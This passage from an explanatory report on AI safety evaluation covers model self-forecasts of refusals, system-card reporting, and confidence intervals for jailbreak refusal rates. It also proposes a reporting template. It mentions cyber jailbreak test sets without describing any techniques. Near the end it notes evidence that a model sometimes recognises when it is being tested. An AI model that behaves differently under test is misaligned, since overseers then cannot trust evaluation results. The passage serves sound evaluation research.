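Forecasts are therefore most useful for deciding what to test next. If the model forecasts that it will answer a class of harmful requests, that class should be tested soon, but a forecast that it will refuse doesn't replace a test. A forecast also comes from the model whose behaviour is in doubt, so it isn't independent evidence.

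### What developers report

Developers' reports now separate many kinds of test. The contents page of a system card that Anthropic published in early 2026 lists separate evaluations for harder harmful requests, harder harmless requests, ambiguous contexts, conversations with several turns and malicious use of agents. Separate results are much more useful than a single score, but they don't show how a model responds when these features are combined.

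In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports results broadly similar to those of earlier models, but with some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm. It dealt with these regressions largely by changing the system prompt on its website, so a company that uses the model with a different prompt would need to test it again.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its set of cyber jailbreaks (attempts to get past the model's refusals), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The precision of that figure depends on how the set is built. If the set had 200 unrelated requests, the 95% interval around 91.5% would be about 88% to 95%. If it had ten requests for each of 20 techniques, with a correlation of 0.2 between results for the same technique, the interval would be about 85% to 98%. Neither interval would apply to techniques unlike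 those in the set.

In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures, Kaur found that only one result included the exact numbers of both failures and trials. None included the information needed to estimate how strongly the trials were correlated. Kaur proposes a template for developers to report all of this, along with what counts as one trial and how often the test detects a model known to be unsafe. Developers already have most of this information when they finish a test, so publishing it would take little extra work.

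In a change dated 9 September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that observing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings. It advises reading those results together with the remaining failures, the limits of monitoring and the evidence that the model sometimes recognises a test.
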